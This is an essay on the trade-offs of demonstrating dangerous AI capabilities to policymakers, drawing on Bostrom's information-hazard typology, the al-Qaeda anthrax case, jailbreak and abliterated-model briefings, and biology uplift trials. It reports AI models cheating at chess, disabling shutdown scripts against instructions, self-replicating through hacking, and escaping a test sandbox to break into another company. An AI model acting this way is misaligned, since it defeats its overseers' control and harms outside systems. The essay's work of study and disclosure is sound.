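# Public demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities: warning policymakers without alerting bad actors

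## What an attention hazard is, and the case of al-Qaeda and anthrax

A capability demonstration informs an audience by showing, live or in a publication, an artificial intelligence (AI) model doing something that could cause serious harm. The audience is often officials or legislators, and the demonstrators are often researchers, AI companies or campaigners who think that officials underrate a danger. A common example is a chatbot helping with a step towards a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such help and add filters to catch the rest (together, the model's safeguards). A demonstration may show that these safeguards fail, or that the model can provide more information than officials had supposed.

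A demonstration that persuades a senator may also alert people with bad intentions to the same capability, even if they only hear about the demonstration. So the demonstrator has to decide whether to show the capability at all, and if so, in what form and to whom.

Demonstrations usually take one of three forms. In a live display, the demonstrator shows an official the model or brings its products into the room, as one biosecurity expert did with a box of test tubes at the White House. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have access to an AI model with a control group who have only what they would otherwise use, such as the internet. The uplift is how much better the group with the model does the task. In a published transcript, readers see the model's own answers, as newspaper readers did in 2026.

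### Bostrom's typology

Most of the vocabulary for arguing about this choice comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, a restriction that becomes awkward in the anthrax case below. It requires only a risk of harm, so something can be an information hazard even if it never causes any, as a post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, points out.

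Bostrom then sorted these hazards by what one person passes to another. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the specifics, because a capable person can work those out. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone raises the risk by drawing attention to a potent fact or possibility that is already "known".

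Spoilers for a detective novel illustrate the difference between giving someone data, giving them an idea and directing their attention. Bostrom counts spoilers as a minor information hazard because they destroy fun that depends on ignorance. If a friend who has finished the book you are halfway through reads you the murderer's confession, she has given you data. If she mentions that the narrator is the killer in some detective stories, a possibility that had never occurred to you, she has given you an idea. If she says only "keep an eye on the gardener", she has directed your attention to a character you have already met. This spoils the mystery because you stop considering the other eleven suspects, even though every clue about the gardener was already in your copy of the book.

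In Bostrom's account, someone who wants to do great harm has countless ways to try, most of which would fail or achieve little. He has to search for the ones worth pursuing, and investigating each one takes time and money. Defenders have already done much of this search, since their job is to find out where they are weakest. When they worry in public, they reveal which methods they think are most worth pursuing. Bostrom's example is a society that talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, and so signals that viral weapons are a more promising field than explosives or chemicals.

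Suppose a group can imagine a hundred methods, has the means to investigate five, and would find only one of them devastating. If it picks at random, its chance of investigating that one is 5 in 100. A public warning that narrows the list to ten, including the devastating one, raises the chance to 5 in 10, even if it reveals no secrets. The warning would not help a group that had already chosen that method, and a group unable to carry it out would only waste money trying.

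Bostrom himself concludes that the better defenders get at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. An adversary who overhears an accurate warning learns which vulnerabilities are the worst.

A demonstration can draw attention to an idea that is already public, because a public idea can still be obscure and each further discussion makes it more salient. Bostrom suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one indication of how promising it is. The easiest defence of a demonstration, that "it's all on the internet anyway", is therefore weak against the charge of drawing attention, though it is a reasonable answer to the charge of spreading data.

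Bostrom adds that the way information is presented can be hazardous apart from its content. A vivid description may set off psychological processes that dry prose would not, which he calls an evocation hazard. This is a particular problem for demonstrators, who usually choose a demonstration over a memorandum because it is more vivid.

The other complication is that clumsy suppression often backfires. An adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. He considers the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A demonstrator who has already gone public therefore cannot count on undoing the effect by suppressing discussion, and a conspicuous black bar across a transcript draws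 attention to what it hides. The argument applies only to concealment that people notice, so it is no reason to think that a quiet decision never to publish will backfire.

Calling a demonstration an attention hazard identifies a harm of unknown size, which is not enough to make a case against demonstrations. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways information can do harm. He expressly left open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information, questions anyone would have to settle before drawing conclusions for policy. He also hoped that investigating risks reduces them on balance.

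### The sugar bag and the memo

People usually cite the case of al-Qaeda and anthrax as evidence that drawing attention to a danger can do real harm. It is the best documented case, but the usual account simplifies it.

In November 1997 the United States was confronting Iraq over United Nations weapons inspections. McKivergan (2004), in *Did the Clinton Administration Also Prepare for an Iraq War?*, collected press reports from that month. According to the *New York Times*, officials at a White House meeting on 14 November decided to use the Sunday morning television interviews for a public campaign about the dangers of biological warfare. The *Washington Post* reported that President Clinton had told his defense secretary, William Cohen, to draw more attention to the threat. On 16 November Cohen appeared on ABC's *This Week*, put a five-pound bag of sugar on the table, and said that this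 much anthrax would kill at least half the population of Washington.

Cohen revealed no technical information. He gave only a quantity, a city and a death toll, and used a prop to make the threat vivid. In Bostrom's terms, the broadcast carried almost no data hazard but considerable attention and evocation hazard.

Cohen explained why he had spoken at a Pentagon press conference nine days later (*DoD News Briefing*, 1997). He said that the public needed educating about these weapons and that there had been a sense of complacency about the inspections. He also announced new measures, including an extra billion dollars over five years to protect troops against chemical and biological attack, and training for emergency workers in 120 American cities. He described the weapons as cheaper and easier to produce than nuclear ones, and showed a photograph from the Tokyo subway, where the Japanese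 sect Aum Shinrikyo had released the nerve agent sarin in March 1995. When a reporter asked whether he had specific evidence that any other group was trying to acquire such weapons, Cohen replied that he had none he could share.

After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed that they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing in 2009 for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, reproduce part of a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to Atef on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention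 to them". The enemy, he explained, kept voicing the worry that such weapons were simple to make and that the materials were easy to get. He attached a reading list of published books and journal articles and urged Atef to find a specialist. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the two men started their programme the following month.

This is unusually good evidence because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, with no public to impress, and he described Bostrom's mechanism twelve years before Bostrom did. The literature was already public, but the group went looking for it only after its enemy's anxiety drew its attention to the weapons. He complained of having overlooked them despite their danger, and said the enemy kept repeating that they were easy to make. That detail matters because AI capability demonstrations are usually meant to show that a model makes a hard thing easier.

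Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons and a persistent critic of American alarm about them, accepts the strongest reading of the memo. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2009), he holds that "severely overheated discussion" in the United States provoked al-Qaeda's efforts. He quotes the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins on a parallel case, "We invented nuclear terror", and would put much of the blame for any future biological attack by terrorists on the people who kept explaining how useful such an attack would be. He also objects that officials passed off assessments of vulnerability (what an attack would do to a city) as assessments of threat (who is able to mount one, and is trying), a criticism that fits the sugar bag well.

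The link to Cohen in particular is conjecture. Zawahiri named nobody, and Pita and Gunaratna say only that he was "possibly" referring to the defense secretary. They also mention a photograph of Cohen with the sugar bag that was allegedly found in Afghanistan, which would be striking if confirmed. Zawahiri wrote of concerns expressed repeatedly, so he was more likely referring to the whole public discussion of those years, which Leitenberg criticizes, than to a single broadcast.

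George Tenet, the director of the CIA at the time, gave a different explanation. In his memoir, which Pita and Gunaratna cite, he dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway. On his account, al-Qaeda's attention was also drawn to a possibility, but by an attack, so officials would have prevented little by keeping quiet afterwards. The two explanations are hard to separate because American officials used the Tokyo attack as their example, so anyone who listened to Cohen's warnings also heard about Aum Shinrikyo.

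Al-Qaeda's interest in unconventional weapons may be older than Zawahiri's memo suggests. When al-Qaeda's leaders formalised their organisation in the early 1990s, it included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, members stepped up their chemical and biological work after the move from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996. Leitenberg himself dates the anthrax effort from 1997. In 1998, after the sugar bag but before the memo, Bin Laden declared that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the whole programme to a longstanding ambition that the leaders regarded as an obligation. If that is right, Zawahiri's "only became aware" cannot be literally true of unconventional weapons in general.

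American warnings may still have influenced al-Qaeda's choice among weapons. An attention hazard requires someone who already wants to do harm and is looking for a way, so evidence of an old ambition does not rule one out. The explanation that fits the most evidence is that al-Qaeda's leaders had their own motive, and American warnings helped move biological weapons up their list. Leitenberg's word "provoked" is therefore too strong. "Steered" would be about right, although the evidence even for that is largely a single sentence by one man.

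It is less clear how far al-Qaeda got after being steered towards anthrax. The programme, code-named "Yogurt", had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a pathogenic strain of anthrax or the vaccines to protect the staff, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor held a bachelor's degree and was working in a laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion of Afghanistan ended the project. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than American intelligence first believed, but Leitenberg calls the work extremely incompetent and says that it had barely begun. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money and better equipment, also failed to obtain a pathogenic strain.

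So part of what al-Qaeda learned from its enemy was wrong. Anthrax can kill a great many people, but making a weapon of it took far more than simple materials, and al-Qaeda's budget of a few thousand dollars suggests the group believed otherwise. Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers only true information, so it fits only half of this case. The false half may have done some good by leading the group into an effort that got nowhere, but that isn't something to rely on. The memo is fair evidence that a public warning can influence what a hostile group tries to do, but not that a warning makes the group able to do it. Al-Qaeda's attempt stalled because it lacked a strain, money and skilled people, none of which a television broadcast could supply. An AI model might supply some of the skill, and how much has to be measured.

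## Live demonstrations for officials: what they show and what they change

### Test tubes, a laptop and a closed room

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a White House briefing. Nobody had yet measured on any scale how much skill a model could supply. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) credits the larger role to Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave him accurate instructions, including which raw materials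 to buy. He put the separate ingredients into the tubes, and a colleague took the box to the meeting.

The Times does not name the virus. The tubes made the demonstration stronger than a chat on a screen would have been, because they showed that the materials could be obtained. But they showed this only for an MIT geneticist, who could also spot a wrong answer, so the demonstration did not show what a person without that training could do.

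That October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might add to biological and other threats. It also made federal research money conditional on buying synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an online essay, dates the briefing to the spring of 2023, so the briefing may well have been one influence on the order, but the timing can't establish that it was. Experts had been recommending DNA screening for nearly two decades, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Others also voiced the same fear in 2023. *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) mentions OpenAI, the RAND Corporation and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had raised it with Congress in July.

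Any influence the briefing had on the order was short-lived, because President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In May he told the White House science office to revise or replace the DNA screening framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, was still asking whether it had done so (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The chatbot's weakness remained after the order was rescinded. Nearly three years after the briefing, ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus when Times reporters tried a standard way around its safeguards.

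CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023 by two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, mainly gives demonstrations. It says it has given more than a hundred briefings, on subjects that include deepfakes, fraud against the elderly, elections and biological risks. Late in 2025 Hansen showed a reporter an app, which TIME described in *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax, and the user could click on any step for clarification. CivAI does not release the app, but it had shown it privately about two dozen times in Washington, to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. Hiregowdara recalled that senior congressional staff who work on national security were shocked to see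 the models do this. He said lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour.

In April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security, invited all House members to a closed session where they could question AI models themselves. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) reproduces Politico's account. The session featured "abliterated" models, which are models with their refusal mechanism disabled. NCITE's researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The one with safeguards refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

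The presenters concealed the names of the models, but members described the session to reporters afterwards, and the committee posted the Politico article on its own website two days later. Representative Andy Ogles told Politico that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", which is uncomfortably close to what Zawahiri remembered his enemy saying about biological weapons. Holding the session behind closed doors kept the models' answers private, but the public still learned that such models exist and are easy to get, which is the information most likely to create an attention hazard.

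### Palisade Research and models that misbehave on their own

CivAI and NCITE showed officials what a person could do with a model, while Palisade Research, another nonprofit, mostly studies what models do unprompted. Its research lead, Dmitrii Volkov, describes the work in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* as building demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade said it does this because the government has little capacity to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI systems and almost no ability to limit systems that pose it. Palisade wants officials to understand the problem before they have to act on it.

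In one experiment, Palisade Research had OpenAI's o1 model play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The model tried to win by altering the record of the board or disabling its opponent. Palisade later found a stronger tendency to do this in o1's successor, o3. In another experiment, it tested whether models would let someone turn them off in the middle of a task. Some disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed not to. In February 2026, Palisade extended the shutdown test to a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

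Palisade also tests how well models hack. In a live competition it ran with the company Hack The Box, AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the top human teams. Its 2026 paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, reports a test in which an agent had to break into a vulnerable machine, steal credentials and start a working copy of an AI model there. A successful copy could then do the same to another machine. A fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese Qwen family copied itself in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which installed copies of Qwen instead of itself, succeeded in 81%.

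Shutdown results give criminals far less help than the self-replication study does. A criminal who reads that a model sabotaged its own off switch learns that his tools might disobey him, which is no use to him. If he reads the self-replication study, he learns that an agent can do a job he may want done, which models do it best, and where to find the source code, which Palisade published. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried less about AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. If they are right, the study's most useful warning is also the part that helps criminals most. Demonstrators who mainly want officials to worry about loss of control can make much of their case with shutdown results, at far less risk.

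### What a display can prove

If lobbyists say that guardrails stop every model from giving instructions for a biological weapon, one set of instructions on Hansen's laptop is enough to refute them. But the staff still needed to ask which model they were looking at. CivAI was showing older models, and the lobbyists may have meant only the newer ones, whose safeguards the companies had tightened. That would be only a partial defence, since older versions often remain available. When Claude refused to answer Times reporters' questions about a crop disease, it suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said that the suggestion was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

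People watching a demonstration can seldom tell whether the model's answer is correct. CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible" because users can interact with it firsthand, which is fair for some of its demonstrations. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a 2025 event in Sacramento for which Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California Assembly, let CivAI use his likeness. He found the clones of his voice and image "strikingly accurate", and he was well placed to judge. But hardly anyone in a congressional office could recognise a faulty recipe for poliovirus. TIME's reporter could not confirm that the recipes would work. Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct", but a single wrong step can ruin an experiment. Google said that it could not verify the recipes' accuracy without reviewing the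 research, and Anthropic's own trials had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below its threshold for danger.

A single demonstration is also little evidence of how often the model answers correctly. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so when Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, tested them for their developers, it asked each of several dozen questions at least ten times. Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, that the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes. A demonstrator can choose a question that works and needs only one right answer, but an attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs a much more reliable model.

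Casagrande, who had carried the box himself, told the senators that this kind of testing could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine or a library. The House session compared a model with safeguards to one without them, which shows what the safeguards block. It doesn't show what either model adds beyond what is already on the internet, which would require a control group.

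Representative Gabe Evans said after the session that models without safeguards answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. It counts a skill as a dangerous capability only if the skill materially weakens an obstacle between a particular person and a particular harm. The main obstacles to building a nuclear bomb are physical, so a fluent answer changes little. Garbarino's question about kidnapping a congressman was probably more informative, because the obstacles to that are much lower.

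A demonstration can address some of these weaknesses if someone checks the results first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for attacks with explosives or on the electrical grid, in under 12 hours each, after investigators got around their safeguards with common techniques. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks are much better evidence that the plans were correct than a legislator can get from watching a screen, although the investigators ran the test only once on each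 platform. GAO also conceded that the information "wasn't new", but claimed that the models put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. This is a claim about uplift, and supporting it would require a control group.

### Viewers who are not surprised

Even a carefully checked demonstration will leave some viewers unmoved. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains why with the example of an optimist who understands software and doubts that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. If this person sees an AI system do something bad, he can look through the code and training data and conclude that of course it did that. Byrnes argues that people who are good enough at reasoning about algorithms are never surprised by how they behave, and that everyone else finds the behaviour obvious in hindsight. An optimist who wasn't worried before therefore sees no reason to start. One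 reader replied that this was a caricature of his own position, but a fair one, and that no number of examples of an AI pursuing a goal somebody had given it would change his attitude.

This response is reasonable for some of Palisade's results. The chess model faced an opponent it could not beat honestly, and cheating was a way to win. The shutdown result is harder to dismiss, since some of the models disabled the shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it.

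Byrnes replies to the optimist that the demonstration is for other people. Some are complacent because they are wrong about how algorithms behave, and a demonstration can correct them. Others are wrong about how people or institutions will behave, or have never thought it through. He suggests backing a demonstration with quotations from people who said that what it shows would not happen. CivAI's meeting with the congressional staff came close to this by accident, because the lobbyists had supplied the quotation two weeks before. A viewer who already assumed that people could get around safeguards would have learned much less from the same demonstration.

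Another reader thought that Byrnes was too pessimistic about sceptics, and compared them to someone who understands the chemistry and design of a gun but cannot believe that such a small piece of metal could hurt him from a distance until you shoot an apple out of his hand. On this view, demonstrations fail only when they are weak. Byrnes granted that some people would change their minds, but argued that no demonstration short of actual deaths could refute, for example, the belief that nobody would be stupid enough to switch on an AI that would go on to kill many people, or that managers or governments would stop anyone who tried. The two therefore disagreed about what share of the people who matter a given demonstration would persuade, and neither had a figure.

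People at Palisade expect models to be able to self-replicate sooner or later, so most of their results would not change their own minds either way. They do the research because a positive result can convince officials who don't share that expectation.

Some sceptics are right not to be persuaded by these demonstrations. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes, told Matsakis that AI cannot replace the hands-on knowledge gained in a laboratory. A chatbot's instructions, however detailed, don't address that objection. She would need to see someone without the training succeed in a laboratory.

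### Evidence of effects on policy

Officials who were alarmed by demonstrations are easy to find, but it is much harder to establish what their alarm led to. Lowenthal called CivAI's presentation a "wake-up call", and Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) relayed a June report that a private demonstration, possibly the one in April, had left a prominent House Republican "scared". After the April session, Representative August Pfluger of Texas told Politico that it was "really scary". But Pfluger (2026) had written to GAO in March to warn about terrorists' use of AI, and MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* notes that the House had passed his bill for annual assessments of that threat the previous November. He was convinced well before the demonstration, so anything he does on the subject now may not be a result of it.

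The clearest signs of influence on officials come from published work. Representative Scott Perry named Palisade in a House hearing as his source for saying that an AI had sometimes put its own goals ahead of its programmers'. Ossoff's letter of June 2026 rests partly on two published demonstrations, which he cites in a footnote. The first, from 2022, showed that someone could retrain a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. In the second, from 2025, researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that screens DNA orders missed many of them, and they proposed a fix. Ossoff used both to press the White House science office on its overdue screening framework. The demonstrations affected what he argued, but the letter asks questions and does not itself change policy.

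This evidence favours published studies partly because their influence is easier to trace. A senator can cite a journal article in a footnote but can't easily cite a private demonstration, even if the demonstration led him to read the article. CivAI's results are especially hard to trace because its founders do not pitch particular policies, so no bill would count as their success.

Real incidents offer a useful comparison with demonstrations. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had, without being instructed to, escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. By 23 July, members of the House had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill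 unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Its sponsors had probably started writing it before the disclosure, since two days is very little time to write a bill.

Legislators' stated reasons are better evidence than the dates, though still imperfect. In an August letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators called the incident a "dramatic example" of the risks and said that the government could not be passive. Representative Ted Lieu, explaining why he had joined a conservative Republican in proposing a bill, cited similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, as well as a day in June when the Commerce Department had to use export controls to get two Anthropic models taken offline. Politicians cite whatever helps a proposal they already favour, but their choice of real incidents does suggest that they expected these to persuade their colleagues. Events other than AI incidents can also prompt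 legislation. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report in which sources said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation in September.

The July incident had an advantage over any demonstration because nobody had staged it. It was also relevant to the beliefs that Byrnes thought demonstrations could not change. According to a timeline relayed by CSIS, weeks earlier OpenAI had caught its models exploiting shared infrastructure, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. This gave people who trusted companies to stop at the first sign of trouble a reason to reconsider that no laptop demonstration could have provided.

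Demonstrations may still have helped officials make sense of the news. Models that break into a company to cheat on a test are doing, on a larger scale, what o1 did when it cheated at chess. Palisade had spent the previous year briefing dozens of policymakers on results of that kind, and says it wants to be the group they call when they suddenly need to understand something new. An official who had heard about the chess games would have had less to learn in July, but this influence would be very hard to find in the text of a bill.

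## Uplift studies: measuring how much the AI adds

### The hackathon at MIT

The testing that Casagrande described to senators in 2023 had no control group, and neither did an experiment that Esvelt and others ran at MIT the same year. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to play bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They chose that virus because it killed tens of millions of people but would probably not spread today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

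The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for one to three hours. One version still had its safeguards and almost always refused openly malicious requests. Developers had altered the other to comply, and it gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nobody had a workable plan by the end, although one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would let more people acquire pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards were, because users could remove them.

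The participants could also search the web, but no group had only the web. So the experiment, like the House session of 2026, cannot show how far the participants would have got in an afternoon with a search engine alone.

A critic of the arguments against open-weight models made this objection in a long online essay and complained that policy papers were citing uncontrolled experiments as evidence. The critic also questioned the purpose of the hackathon, since a test of a 2023 model is barely relevant to a conclusion about future models.

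One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed having one and decided against it. The author conceded that without it, the paper could not show that the open-weight models of the time significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the warning about future models, arguing that a model is more like a cheap expert tutor than a library, and that models would get better at tutoring. The author added that the team could perhaps have made that argument without any experiment, but that people in policy would have found it less clear.

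The hackathon was therefore closer to a capability demonstration than to an uplift study. It illustrated a forecast for officials but did not add evidence for it. To find out whether the forecast was right, researchers would have to measure how much later models could help people.

### How researchers calculate uplift

The usual measure of uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 20 out of 100 novices complete a task with an AI model and only 5 out of 100 complete it without the model, the ratio is 4, meaning the model made success four times as likely. If 20 out of 100 also complete it without the model, the ratio is 1, and the model added nothing, however impressive its answers look. A ratio below 1 means the model made success less likely.

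The ratio is hard to interpret without the two rates. A fourfold uplift can mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 0.01% to 0.04%, and an official would worry much more about the first.

The two groups also need to differ only in whether they have the model. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might all choose the AI, and the researchers would partly be measuring motivation. Random assignment prevents this, although in a small study chance can still put most of the dexterous people in one group. The control group usually gets the internet because, as Anthropic argues, AI should be compared with the most accessible alternative.

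### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* introduces the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They gave 76 of them the internet alone and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

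Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, which together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. They worked alone, with safety training but no technical help, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had chosen completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The group with AI did slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.79, but nine successes in total are too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

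Fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and practised forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had low statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had raised it to about 17%.

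Most of the other measures modestly favoured the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each stage but one.

The researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model to use all this information. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper figure matches the earlier one by coincidence). The probability that AI helps at all is about 86% under this model. They added the analysis after the fact, so it deserves less trust than a measure they had committed to in advance, but it draws on far more than nine successes. It suggests that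 AI probably helped a little, may not have helped at all, and almost certainly did not make novices five times as likely to succeed.

Those conclusions apply to the conditions of the trial. The participants had a fully stocked laboratory, which a terrorist would have to build and supply, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. But they worked alone for four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home, limits that a determined group would not accept.

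### Computer-based tasks and the figure of 4.16

The other large study of 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), took place entirely on computers. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, the pandemic-focused nonprofit SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI.

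AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates like the one in the laboratory trial.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. At 17% they are 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.205. The second figure is about 3.9 times the first, which differs from 4.16 only because the percentages are rounded. The novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate (17 / 5).

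The difference is small here because correct answers were rare. If the control group had answered half the questions correctly, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without this explanation, and officials are likely to see the number in that form. They should ask for the two percentages, which also show that novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong.

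The effect is still large. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the study does not show that a novice with a chatbot is better than an expert with enough time.

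On one of the eight sets, AI made no clear difference: participants without it scored 58%, against 53% for those with it. The researchers had given all the participants the key scientific paper for that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model would otherwise have helped. This is only a plausible guess, because they also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer. If it is right, much of what a model adds is showing people where to look, which is also how an attention hazard helps an attacker.

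### Why both results can be true

One study tested answers to questions about failed experiments, which a model can supply, while the other was a laboratory trial in which participants had to carry out the procedures by hand. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

They also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many separate questions, whereas the laboratory study's main measure required a participant to complete three difficult tasks. Suppose that AI doubles the share of novices who reach the last step from 20% to 40%, but only one in ten of those who reach it can complete it, with or without AI. In groups of 76, about three people with AI would finish and one or two without it. The doubling would be almost invisible in the final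 count but clear in the intermediate stages.

Novices may also get less out of a model than it can give. In the computer-based study, the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a model might have spotted a problem in one. More practice might not have fixed this, since the participants who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest.

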